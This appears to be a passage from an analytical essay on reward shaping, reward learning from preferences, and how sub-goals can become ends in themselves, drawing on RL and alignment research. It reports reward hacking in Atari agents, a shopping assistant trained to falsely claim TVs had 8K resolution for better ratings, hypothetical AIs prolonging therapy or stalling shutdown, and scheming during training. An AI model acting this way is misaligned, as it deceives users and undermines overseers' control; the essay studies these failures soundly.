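If γ is less than 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks towards 0 as the route gets longer. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't change because it depends only on the starting state. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and their ranking stays the same.

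Potentials can also reward sub-goals. In one of Ng and colleagues' tests, an agent has to pick up four flags in order and then go to a final square. Each flag raises the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the direct journey, so if the estimate is 40 steps, each flag adds 8. The agent can't earn the 8 twice for the same flag, because the state records which flags it already has.

The ideal potential is V*(s), the value of the state under the best policy. With a bonus based on this potential, the agent can choose the best action by looking only at the next reward. The designer usually doesn't know V* in advance, but a rough estimate can still help. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding such a bonus has the same effect on learning as using the potentials as the agent's initial value estimates. The sub-goal therefore remains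 a means, because the bonus only gives the agent a first guess about what leads to reward, which experience can correct.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that any other type of added bonus may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. With such knowledge, other changes can be safe, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of safe changes for a given task. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, most successes in robot learning have used simpler, direct bonuses, which don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same. A direct bonus does no harm if the robot can't gain by collecting it repeatedly, but the designer has to check this for each task.

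### Mixing reward with value

A designer can safely put everything they know about which states are promising into a potential, because the agent earns reward only for changes in potential. Rewarding the agent for being in a promising state is much riskier. Marklund and colleagues call this mistake conflation and show that even a small amount of it can ruin an agent's behaviour.

They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run. Let r(s) be the true reward of a state, which expresses only terminal goals. V*(s) is again the value of the state under the best policy, but here it adds up how far each later reward is above or below the long-run average. A proxy reward r̂, which the agent maximises in place of r, conflates the two if

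c × r̂(s) + k = (1 − β) × r(s) + β × V*(s)

in every state, for some c above 0, some k, and some β above 0 and no higher than 1. The number β is the degree of conflation. At 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward and one part value. The definition includes c and k because doubling every reward, or adding 5 to every reward, makes no difference to which policy is best.

The example has three states. The reward is 0 in the common state, −1 at the sub-goal and M, a large number, at the terminal goal. In the common state and at the sub-goal, the agent can stay or move. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds with probability ε and takes the agent to the sub-goal. Moving from the sub-goal always leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state.

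Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/100. An agent that always tries to move spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one at the sub-goal and one at the terminal goal. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step, which is the most any policy can achieve.

Now suppose the proxy gives the sub-goal +1 instead of −1. Under the proxy, the intended policy earns 21 every 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while staying at the sub-goal earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

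A company would make the same mistake if it paid a salesman $20 for each sale and $1 for each day of negotiation, when a new customer came only every hundred days. The salesman would earn the most by negotiating with his first customer forever.

We can see how much conflation this takes by setting the value of the common state to 0. The sub-goal then has a value of about 18.6 and the terminal goal about 19.8. The sub-goal's value is high because a reward of 20 comes one step later. The table shows the proxy for several degrees of conflation, with c = 1 and k = 0.

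| Degree of conflation | Proxy reward at the sub-goal | Proxy reward at the terminal goal | Intended policy, proxy reward per step | Staying at the sub-goal, proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 20 | 0.19 | −1 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 19.99 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.96 | 19.98 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 18.63 | 19.81 | 0.38 | 18.63 |

Staying becomes the better choice when the degree of conflation reaches about 0.06. When M is large and ε is small, this threshold is roughly ε + 1/M. Raising the reward for the terminal goal therefore makes the agent more sensitive to conflation, because the sub-goal's value rises along with it.

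Marklund and colleagues prove in their first theorem that no fixed degree of conflation is safe in this example. However small the degree, an agent that maximises the proxy will earn −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. Their proof assumes that ε is below β/3 and M is above 9/β². For a degree of 0.1, the proof requires M to be above 900, but the agent already fails when M is 20, so these conditions are much stricter than necessary.

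### Why so little conflation is enough

The sub-goal is valuable only because the terminal goal comes next. An agent that stays at the sub-goal earns credit for the same 20 at every step without ever collecting it.

The long wait also matters. If the agent could leave the common state immediately, the cycle would take three steps, and with +1 at the sub-goal the intended policy would seem to earn 21/3 = 7 per step. The agent would then have no reason to stay.

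Marklund and colleagues also explain the theorem geometrically. Each policy determines the fraction of time the agent spends in each of the three states, and these fractions fix a point in a triangle. Each corner represents spending all the time in one state, with the common state at the bottom left, the sub-goal at the bottom right and the terminal goal at the top. The agent can spend at most 1/102 of its time at the terminal goal, so every point it can reach lies in a thin strip along the bottom.

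A reward function corresponds to a direction across this picture, and the best policy is the reachable point farthest in that direction. The true reward points almost straight up, towards the terminal goal. The top of the reachable strip peaks near the left and slopes gently down to the right. Conflation tilts the reward direction to the right, and once the tilt exceeds the slope, the right-hand edge becomes the farthest point. Because the slope is so gentle, a slight tilt moves the best point all the way from the intended policy to the sub-goal.

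Conflation is therefore dangerous in an environment where the agent can rarely return to the states with high reward, but can often return to, or stay in, a state that has high value and a reward well below average. Many ordinary tasks seem to have both features. For example, a builder hands over a finished house only once a year but could keep revising the plans every day.

### How a learned reward picks up value

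Designers often find it too hard to write a reward function by hand, so they have a program learn one from people's choices. In the usual method, which Paul Christiano and others popularised in 2017, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The program assumes that the probability of choosing the first clip is

σ(sum of rewards in the first clip − sum of rewards in the second),

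where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and gives 0.5 when the sums are equal. It then looks for the rewards that best fit the choices.

This formula assumes that people judge only what happens in the clip. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which that seems wrong. A person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly, and each step carries a small penalty. In one clip the robot takes one step away from the treasure, and in the other it takes two steps towards it. The formula predicts that the person will prefer the first clip because its total penalty is smaller, but most people would surely prefer the second. Similarly, a chess player who cares only about winning will usually prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen.

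Marklund and Van Roy therefore assume that people score a clip by

sum of rewards in the clip + value of its final state,

where the value is whatever the person expects to follow, correctly or not. Two papers from 2026, *SP3O* and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, also propose training methods that allow for people's expectations about what comes after a clip.

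If people choose this way and the program uses the standard formula, it will record value as reward. Suppose one clip shows the agent moving from the common state to the sub-goal, and the other shows it staying in the common state. The person prefers the first because it leaves the agent one step from the terminal goal. The formula has no term for what happens after a clip ends, so the program can fit the choice only by giving the sub-goal a higher reward than the common state.

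Marklund and colleagues' second theorem makes this precise. If every comparison is between two single moves from the same state, the comparisons link all the states together, and the program has unlimited data, then the reward it learns equals the person's value function plus a constant. If that value function is correct, this is conflation of degree 1.

The third theorem applies this to the three-state example. An agent that maximises the learned reward earns −1 per step whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε is 1/100. With longer clips, the program learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone, but even a small share of value can cause the same failure.

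The person in these theorems sensibly prefers a clip that ends one step from success. The program mistakenly treats the person's forecast as part of what the person wants.

### Evidence from Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine video games without showing them the score. The agents learned from an expert's recorded play and from comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most experiments, a program compared the clips by checking which one scored more points. In the others, human contractors compared them and were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip.

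The contractors seem to have judged more than that. In Pong and Breakout, they prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so it was sometimes worth it for the agent to let the ball drop and get an easy hit after the restart. They also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and useless behaviour.

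Agents trained on the contractors' choices did clearly worse than agents trained on score-based comparisons in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They did better only in Beamrider, probably because the contractors' extra guidance happened to help there. Random labelling mistakes also explain part of the poor result in Montezuma's Revenge.

Marklund and colleagues cite two other cases from the same study. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key, but one trained agent stayed on the top rung. In Private Eye, an agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding and kept earning learned reward without catching him.

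These cases closely resemble the three-state example, but they are weaker evidence that people's expectations cause the problem. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation of this type only when they froze a finished reward function and trained a new agent on it. The frozen functions seem to have been trained on comparisons made by a program that counts the points in each clip, which involves no expectations about what comes next. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the problem to imprecise timing. If a clip shows an agent climbing a ladder and then taking a key, the comparison doesn't show which moment earned the points, so the learner may credit the ladder. A sub-goal can therefore be rewarded even when the judge looks only at what has happened.

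When comparisons continued during training, the agents didn't get stuck permanently. Once an agent began to exploit a loophole, new clips showed it doing so, and the judge could mark those clips down.

### Therapy and shutdown

Marklund and colleagues add two hypothetical examples with higher stakes. One is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist may ask a patient who washes compulsively to hold off for a minute, and then for gradually longer periods. If the AI's reward includes credit for each short success, it may keep asking for one-minute delays forever, because a cured patient would stop coming and the AI would earn no more reward.

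The developer would presumably notice this and correct the reward. Marklund and colleagues reply that the AI might then settle on another sub-goal, which would also need correcting.

In the other example, people want an AI system to shut down, so each step towards shutdown is a sub-goal. If the system earns reward for those steps, it has a reason to keep taking them without ever finishing. The usual worry is that an AI will avoid shutdown because it needs to keep running to achieve its other goals. Here it would avoid shutdown because somebody had rewarded the preparations. (An agent may also come to pursue a sub-goal for its own sake when the reward was correct, but that has different causes.)

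### What the theorems leave open

The first and third theorems cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in any environment with high rewards that are hard to revisit and promising states that are easy to revisit, but they have not proved this in general. The second theorem covers any environment with finitely many states and actions, but it requires unlimited data and comparisons of a particular type.

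The definition of conflation is also strict, since it requires the same mixture of reward and value in every state. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be so regular. But an agent can stay at a sub-goal even without that regularity. In the numerical example, it does so whenever the proxy reward there is above about 0.2, as long as the other two rewards are correct. A designer could easily set the reward that high by accident, without knowing anything about V*.

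The paper appeared in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026. Nobody seems to have published a direct reply, and the strongest counterargument comes from earlier work.

### Rewarding steps instead of places

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) ask why the standard method has worked so well even though it seems to misdescribe how people choose. They assume that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the agent's actions fell short of the best available. Some of them had found earlier that regret predicts human choices better than the sum of rewards does.

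If people choose by regret, the program that thinks it is learning a reward is really learning the advantage of each action, which is

A(s, a) = value of taking action a in state s − value of s under the best policy.

The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. An agent that treats advantages as rewards can't gain reward by repeating a loop, and it does best by taking the best action every time. Knox and colleagues show that using advantages as rewards is the same as adding Ng and colleagues' bonus to the true reward, with V* as the potential.

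In the three-state example, trying to move has an advantage of 0. Staying in the common state has an advantage of about −0.19, and staying at the sub-goal has an advantage of about −1.19, so an agent that maximises advantage behaves as intended.

This is compatible with Marklund and colleagues' second theorem, although the two seem to conflict. Both results can even apply to the same choices, because regret ranks two clips exactly as the sum of rewards plus the final value does if the clips start in the same state and nothing depends on chance. The results differ because the program in the second theorem can reward only states, so an agent that stays at the sub-goal receives the reward again at every step. Knox and colleagues' program can reward actions, so it can favour moving to the sub-goal and penalise staying there.

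In practice, the program learns the advantages only approximately. If the two clips in each pair have the same length, adding 1 to every advantage would fit the data equally well. Some loops may then earn a positive total, and an agent that adds up its rewards will never finish the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent may finish too soon.

Knox and colleagues compared this kind of agent with one that picks the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 training runs on small grids, and in 73 of those, the total for the best loop correctly predicted which did better. Training on clips that continue after the task has ended, with no further reward, brought the highest advantage in each state closer to 0 but didn't remove the problem.

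Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT and several similar systems trained them to maximise the learned score of each reply, without adding the scores of later replies. A chatbot trained this way gains nothing by keeping a conversation at a promising stage, whereas an agent that maximises its total score over a long task could gain a lot by staying at such a stage.

### Separating reward from value

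A program can try to account for how people's expectations affect their choices. Marklund and Van Roy have it learn two functions at once, a reward for each step and a value for the state where a clip ends. They prove that if a person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, any pair of functions that fits all the person's preferences contains a correct reward. This is true even if the person is wrong about how the environment works, because those mistakes go into the value function.

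A test of the method used a five-by-five grid and two simulated people, who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One wrongly believed that the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for such a small grid.

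The method also works if people judge only the rewards in a clip, since the program can then set every value to 0. But it can fail if people judge by regret and have false beliefs about the environment.

Comparing clips that end in the same state makes learning faster, because the final values cancel. In the three-state example, one clip could show the agent waiting in the common state before moving to the sub-goal, and the other could show it moving to the sub-goal immediately and waiting there. Both end at the sub-goal, so a person who prefers the first clip must dislike waiting there. An assistant could likewise use the substitution test to find out whether Alice enjoys vegetables, by asking what she would eat if her health would be the same either way.

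Another solution is to compare complete runs instead of short clips, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does, so that nothing is left to anticipate. But a choice between two long runs gives little information about which steps made the difference, which makes it harder for the program to assign credit.

An AI may also be able to influence the expectations of the people who judge its behaviour. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied a shopping assistant that knows the features of three products and advises a customer who can't see all of those features. The customer scores 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that lacks a required feature. The score for buying a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

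When simulated customers rated the assistant right after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction while their true benefit fell below zero. In one case, the assistant falsely told a customer that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. The customers were rating what they expected from the purchase, and the assistant had learned to raise their expectations.

Liang and colleagues then had another model simulate the purchase and its outcome before the customer gave a rating. With this change, both satisfaction and true benefit rose during training, and the assistant admitted that none of the televisions had 8K resolution. A study with human participants also favoured the new method. The simulation may be wrong, but as long as it doesn't depend on what the assistant said, the assistant can't get a better rating by encouraging the error. The simulation also has to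 cover a long enough period. If it ended a week after the purchase, customers would still have to guess whether the television would last.

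## How a sub-goal can become an end in itself

An agent can come to want a means for its own sake even if nobody gives it a faulty reward function. John Stuart Mill held that people desire only happiness as an end, so he had to explain why some of them desire money or virtue for its own sake. In *Of What Sort of Proof the Principle of Utility Is Susceptible*, a chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argues that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", since people want it for what it buys. But they associate it with those things, and some come to desire it intensely for itself. Virtue can change in the same way, so that someone who loves it disinterestedly wants it as part of happiness and no longer only as a means to it. On Mill's account, then, a sub-goal can become part of the goal it used to serve.

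Mill held that people can come to want money for itself, as part of their happiness. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore calls this a glaring contradiction. Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and Moore asks how coins could be part of either. If people want money for itself, then pleasure isn't the only thing they want.

Moore's objection counts against Mill's theory that people want only happiness, but not against his account of how their wants change. It does show that this account is ambiguous. One miser may hoard coins because counting them pleases him, so money is still a means to pleasure, though a more direct one than before. Another may want the coins for their own sake. We can tell them apart with the substitution test. If a pill gave each of them the same pleasure while his coins went to somebody else, only the second would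 lose something he wanted.

### Strategies that harden into values

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks this kind of change is common enough to make the distinction between terminal goals and sub-goals confused. He argues that people develop strategies for achieving their early values, and that these strategies crystallise and people then develop further strategies to serve them. On this view, goals differ in how much power they have over other goals and in how hard they are to replace, and no further property makes some of them terminal.

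Ngo compares goals to genes. The genes for chlorophyll are so essential to plants that evolution hardly ever changes them. A biologist could call these genes "terminal" and the rest "instrumental", and would correctly predict that the rest evolve in ways that help pass the chlorophyll genes on. But evolution does not preserve chlorophyll for its own sake. Those genes came early and many later ones depend on them, so they are hard to replace without breaking something else.

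Ngo contrasts this with a picture he associates with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an agent first gathers resources and later uses them for what it values. An agent that wanted paperclips might collect galaxies for a very long time before making any paperclips. Ngo thinks an agent also builds its values while it grows, and that it should look for new goals that combine the most important parts of its existing ones.

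One critic replied that each gene spreads by favouring its own copies, and that the evolution of a species doesn't aim to pass on any genes. Ngo could accept this, since he also denies that there are terminal genes. A more serious weakness of the analogy is that evolution has no beliefs or desires, so the fact that it doesn't care about chlorophyll is little evidence of whether a creature with desires wants some things for their own sake.

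The best reply to Ngo also relies on beliefs. Sub-goals change with beliefs, as with the man who came to think penicillin would harm his sister, but someone who likes the taste of chocolate may want it even while believing it is bad for them. A false belief can therefore make a sub-goal mistaken in a way that it can't make a terminal goal mistaken.

How hard a goal is to replace is separate from whether it is wanted for its own sake. A commuter may take the same bus for twenty years and find it very hard to switch, even though she has only ever wanted to get to work. She may also love a new song for its own sake and tire of it within a week. Ngo could answer that people often forget why they adopted a strategy, which leaves no belief to test. A man who learned as a child that honest people keep their friends may now be honest even when no friend would ever find out. But that man now wants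 to be honest for its own sake, so Ngo's answer would describe how a terminal goal can begin, much as Mill did.

It is also unclear how often strategies become goals in this way. One commenter pointed out that people never grow to love many jobs, however long they depend on them for money. People also love some things after trying them once, even though the activity had served no earlier purpose. The commenter recognised Ngo's process in some of their own values, mostly from childhood, which seems a fair estimate of how common the process is.

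### Whether hardening is a defect

Another reply compared a mind to a growing company. The founders hire people, who hire others, and the company usually fires anyone who stops being useful. But some employees become hard to fire, and the company may end up serving profit, publicity and its executives' bonuses more than its original purpose. If the founders could prevent this without any downside, it would be strange for them not to. If so, sub-goals that are hard to drop even when they stop being useful are a defect that a better reasoner would remove. The sharp distinction between terminal goals and sub-goals would then describe such a reasoner, even if it doesn't describe most people.

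Ngo doubts such a button could exist. He says an agent can't create new goals without making them terminal to some extent, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture. A critic replied that people can often work out what to do directly from a goal, at least in small cases, and asked why larger plans should be any different.

*The AI alignment problem as a consequence of the recursive nature of plans*, a blog post, suggests that people come to treat sub-goals as ends in themselves because they can't keep a whole plan in mind. Nobody can simply "become rich", so a person has to divide that goal into sub-goals, and divide those again, until they reach actions. The post's example is a plan with about 20 levels. If every goal in it split into just two, the bottom level would contain 2¹⁹, or 524,288, actions. People therefore concentrate on a nearby sub-goal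 and forget much of what lies above it. According to the post, someone who wants to be a lawyer for its own sake will probably do better at becoming one than someone who sees it as a step towards something else. The danger is that people may work all their lives for a prestigious career and then not know why they wanted it.

*The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (2026), a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, also finds possible benefits in persistence that looks irrational. Sticking to a goal may save mental effort, protect decisions from interference, and keep people motivated when no reward is in sight.

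However, these benefits don't require anyone to want the sub-goal for itself. A runner can follow her training plan every morning without asking why, and throw it away on the day the organisers cancel the race. She only needs to leave the plan unquestioned most of the time, while still being able to notice when it has lost its purpose. The review proposes something similar, with separate processes for choosing a goal, carrying it out, and comparing it with other sources of reward. So limited minds have good reason to pursue sub-goals without thinking about their terminal goals, but this doesn't show that they have to replace those terminal goals.

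### Clean and messy goals

An AI might keep its sub-goals separate from its terminal goals better than people do. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AIs will fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith contrasts two ways a system could be goal-directed. In a clean system, one part holds the goal and another, the "goal-pursuing engine", holds the knowledge and planning ability needed to achieve it. If the goal changed, the same engine would pursue the new one. Yudkowsky's simple decision system works this way because it keeps utilities and probabilities in separate lists.

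In a messy system, behaviour comes from a tangle of rules of thumb, impulses and desires that operate in particular situations, so it may be hard to tell which parts are terminal goals, which are sub-goals, and which are beliefs or skills. Carlsmith says he isn't fully clear about the distinction between messy and cleaner systems, and treats it as a matter of degree. He puts people somewhere in the middle, since they can reason about an unfamiliar task but also take a cookie as they pass the jar without having decided to.

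Explicit reasoning helps in new situations, while rules of thumb are quick in familiar ones. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons about every trade, but the same instincts might fail in cryptocurrency trading. If the trader kept following them there, an observer might think he valued them for their own sake, when he had only failed to adjust.

In a messy system, what an agent wants can also affect how well it does a job. Carlsmith imagines two equally able applicants for work on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but loves doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably be better at it, because horror and pity will distract Bob. This supports the claim about the two lawyers, but Carlsmith also mentions spies who work successfully for governments they despise. Training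 that turned Bob into Fred would have to change his feelings and habits of attention as well as his reason for applying.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, calling the story of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic because it assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper argues that knowledge and values evolved together in living things and serve the same drive to survive and grow. This may explain why the two are hard to separate in people, but it doesn't show that they must be in every intelligent system. A noughts-and-crosses program that searches every possible game will play perfectly to lose if a programmer reverses the scores for winning and losing. It is much less clear whether knowledge and values could be separated so completely in a large neural network.

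### Whether a mind needs a fixed goal

Even a messy mind might have one permanent goal in overall control. *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, a 2022 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, describes such a goal as a "wrapper" around the mind's other abilities. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can.) An AI that wants paperclips might play chess well because it has a routine for winning at chess. The wrapper controls when the routine runs, but it doesn't help choose the moves, because the goal of making paperclips includes nothing about chess. The routines have no control over the wrapper, so nothing they do can change the terminal goal.

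Nostalgebraist asks why anyone should expect an AI to have one fixed goal that directs everything it does. People became far more capable than other apes without one. They can still reason across many areas of life, for instance by planning to win a chess tournament so they can use the prize money to rent a car and buy milk. Their goals change over time, and they often welcome the change. An AI like that might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion. Nostalgebraist thinks it could still displace people as the dominant species, but that this would be less bad than a powerful AI with a fixed and wrong goal.

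One reply was that minds with changing goals tend to become more stable as they become more capable. Suppose Alice turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants different things. Alice might turn a switch on and the werewolf might turn it off, so both waste their effort. Once either one is clever enough, it has reason to chain up the other, or to agree on a compromise that both will follow from then on.

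The argument works best when the goals conflict sharply and each side can foresee the other's actions. Someone whose taste drifts from rock to jazz over ten years rarely tries to stop it, because the person who still likes rock has very little to lose. The reply gives a reason to expect some pressure towards stable goals, but not a single goal that never changes. Another commenter observed that a mind with shifting goals would still want money and other widely useful things, so some danger would remain even without a wrapper.

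### Whether it is irrational to abandon a goal

If a clever agent would protect its terminal goals, it would also try to stop its sub-goals from displacing them. The standard argument that an agent would protect its terminal goals uses the example of Gandhi. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. Many alignment researchers conclude that almost any capable agent will try to keep its present goals, whatever they are.

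Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing ends for good reasons. The standard argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality. But they argue that abandoning a goal never violates means-rationality, because before the change the agent hasn't yet failed to take the required means, and afterwards it no longer has the goal.

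In an example that a critic adapted from the paper, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She knows this, but she paints all day and doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall and stops painting. Because she stops only after losing the goal, Southan and his co-authors find no moment at which she was irrational. The critic thinks she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and chose not to take a necessary means to it.

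In the online discussion of the paper, several people traced the disagreement to how an agent evaluates its future. Let V₀ be what the agent values when it chooses, and Vₜ what it will value at a later time t. It can try to maximise either

sum over t of V₀(sₜ) or sum over t of Vₜ(sₜ).

Suppose an agent wants paperclips and can make ten a day for two days. Overnight, it can switch to wanting cakes or raindrops instead. If it switches to cakes, it will bake ten on the second day. A thousand raindrops will fall that day whatever the agent wants. Each item is worth 1 to an agent that wants it.

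| How the agent scores its future | Keep wanting paperclips | Switch to cakes | Switch to raindrops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips on the first day only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Paperclips on both days (V₀) | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Each day by that day's goal (Vₜ) | 20 | 20 | 1,010 |

Only the second rule gives the agent a reason to keep its goal. Under the third, it would switch to whichever goal was easiest to satisfy, which one commenter found strange.

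Critics accused the paper of assuming the first or third rule, but Southan denied assuming either. He claimed only that abandoning a goal isn't a failure of means-rationality. He wasn't claiming that an agent gains anything by giving up a goal, or predicting that an agent would give one up. He agreed that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it.

Southan's argument fits goals that matter to someone only as long as he has a certain desire. For example, someone who plans to eat at eight because he expects to be hungry won't mind if his hunger disappears at seven. But a mother who wants her children to be safe would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about them, because she wants them to be safe even if she stops wanting it. For goals like hers, the critic is right that giving up the goal means giving up the result. Another commenter objected that a goal without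 any desire for the result is hardly a goal, and Southan replied that he was working on a paper about that question.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow applies decision theory to agents with randomly selected desires and reaches a different result. He finds that instrumental rationality biases these agents towards keeping their desires but does not strictly require it. The two conclusions are compatible, since a choice can be more likely to serve an agent's desires without being the only rational one.

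However, the debate concerns agents that choose whether to change their goals. People seldom decide to start loving money, and a program in training doesn't choose what it will learn. An agent that would refuse Gandhi's pill could still acquire a new terminal goal gradually, without having to decide on it.

### Agents that gathered too many keys

Experiments with reinforcement learning come closest to showing a sub-goal that persists after it stops being useful. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play a game in a maze that contains keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by touching it. Touching a chest while holding a key opens the chest and uses up the key. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests, so the reward function correctly expresses the terminal goal.

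The agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When it was tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

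Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible and occasionally visit a chest. This strategy worked well in training, and collecting keys may have been easier to learn because it happens earlier and more often than opening chests. Langosco and colleagues call the general problem goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

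Training on some mazes with more keys than chests can correct the mistake. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar game with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes. With ordinary training, agents still collected too many keys unless about 10% or more of the training mazes were like the test mazes.

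They also prove that training may leave the wrong goal in place if the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour in only a small share, α, of the training mazes. Scores are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent with the wrong goal can do perfectly in the other mazes, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. If α is 0.01 and training may stop anywhere within 0.02 of the best score, it may stop while the agent still has the wrong goal.

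Their remedy is to have a second program look for mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and train it on those. An agent that ignores the chests does badly in mazes with many spare keys, so the program gives it more of those mazes. When the researchers supplied the exact best score for each maze, the most flexible version of this method worked well even if only one original training maze in 100,000 was of this kind. When the program had to estimate the best score from the agent's past results, the same version did worse than ordinary training. Because the agent rarely did well by chance in mazes with few chests, the program underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

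### What the behaviour can't show

Langosco's agent gathered spare keys, but this does not show that it had come to want keys for their own sake. An agent that wanted only chests, and falsely expected to find more of them, would do the same, as would one that had learned to move towards any key it saw without representing a goal at all. A person with that false expectation would stop on learning that there were no more chests, but nobody can explain this to an agent that has learned only from pictures of mazes.

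Langosco and colleagues define an agent's "behavioural objective" as the reward it appears to optimise, and say that other objectives might explain the same behaviour. They also say that their experiments don't show mesa-optimisation, in which a trained network runs its own internal search for ways to achieve a goal.

Another of their experiments suggests that an agent may have no single inner goal. They trained an agent on a game that rewarded it for getting a coin, which always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent had one part that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated the value of each situation during training. When the researchers made the wall passable, the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of it, but the part that chose actions kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic appeared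 to favour reaching the wall, while the other part appeared to favour moving right.

### Goals that outlast their training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested more directly whether early goals persist. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then retrained most of them on a second object. This gave 108 agents with different training histories. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 runs for each of 276 pairs of objects.

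The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent, then used a function σ to turn the difference between two objects' scores into the probability that the agent would choose one over the other. Programs that learn rewards from people's choices use the same function. When fitted to three quarters of the data, the scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

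Agents still favoured the features of their first object after training on the second. If the two objects shared a feature, such as shape, agents valued that feature more and the second object's new features less than they otherwise would have. In those cases, reversing the training order could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

These results fit Ngo's view that early goals shape later ones and are harder to replace. But the first object was never a means to the second, so the experiment shows only that a goal can persist, not that a sub-goal can become terminal. The second stage in these runs also contained only the new object, so the agents had no chance to learn that the old one had become worthless.

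### A language model and a useless key

A large language model has already learned a lot about keys before anyone puts it in a maze. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on small grids written out as text in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model could see the whole grid and had to reach a goal square, moving one step at a time. The instructions explained the symbols for keys and doors.

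In the first type of grid, the model needed a key to open a locked door that blocked the way. In the second, there was a key but no door. In the third, two equally short routes led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The researchers compared this grid with the same grid without the key. They ran each of the first two types 100 times and used 100 pairs of runs for the third.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key | Moves that were optimal |
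|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% | 97.2% |
| Two routes, key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% | 76.0% |
| Two routes, no key | 75.5% | – | 74.3% |

The model handled the sub-goal without difficulty when the key was useful. When the key was useless, the model still picked it up in about one run in six, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Wrong moves were rare, though, and some would have led towards the key by chance. The 67.3% is stronger evidence of a pull, since a model with no preference between the two routes would have taken each about half the time. The success rate with the key was only about four runs in a hundred lower, which could easily be chance.

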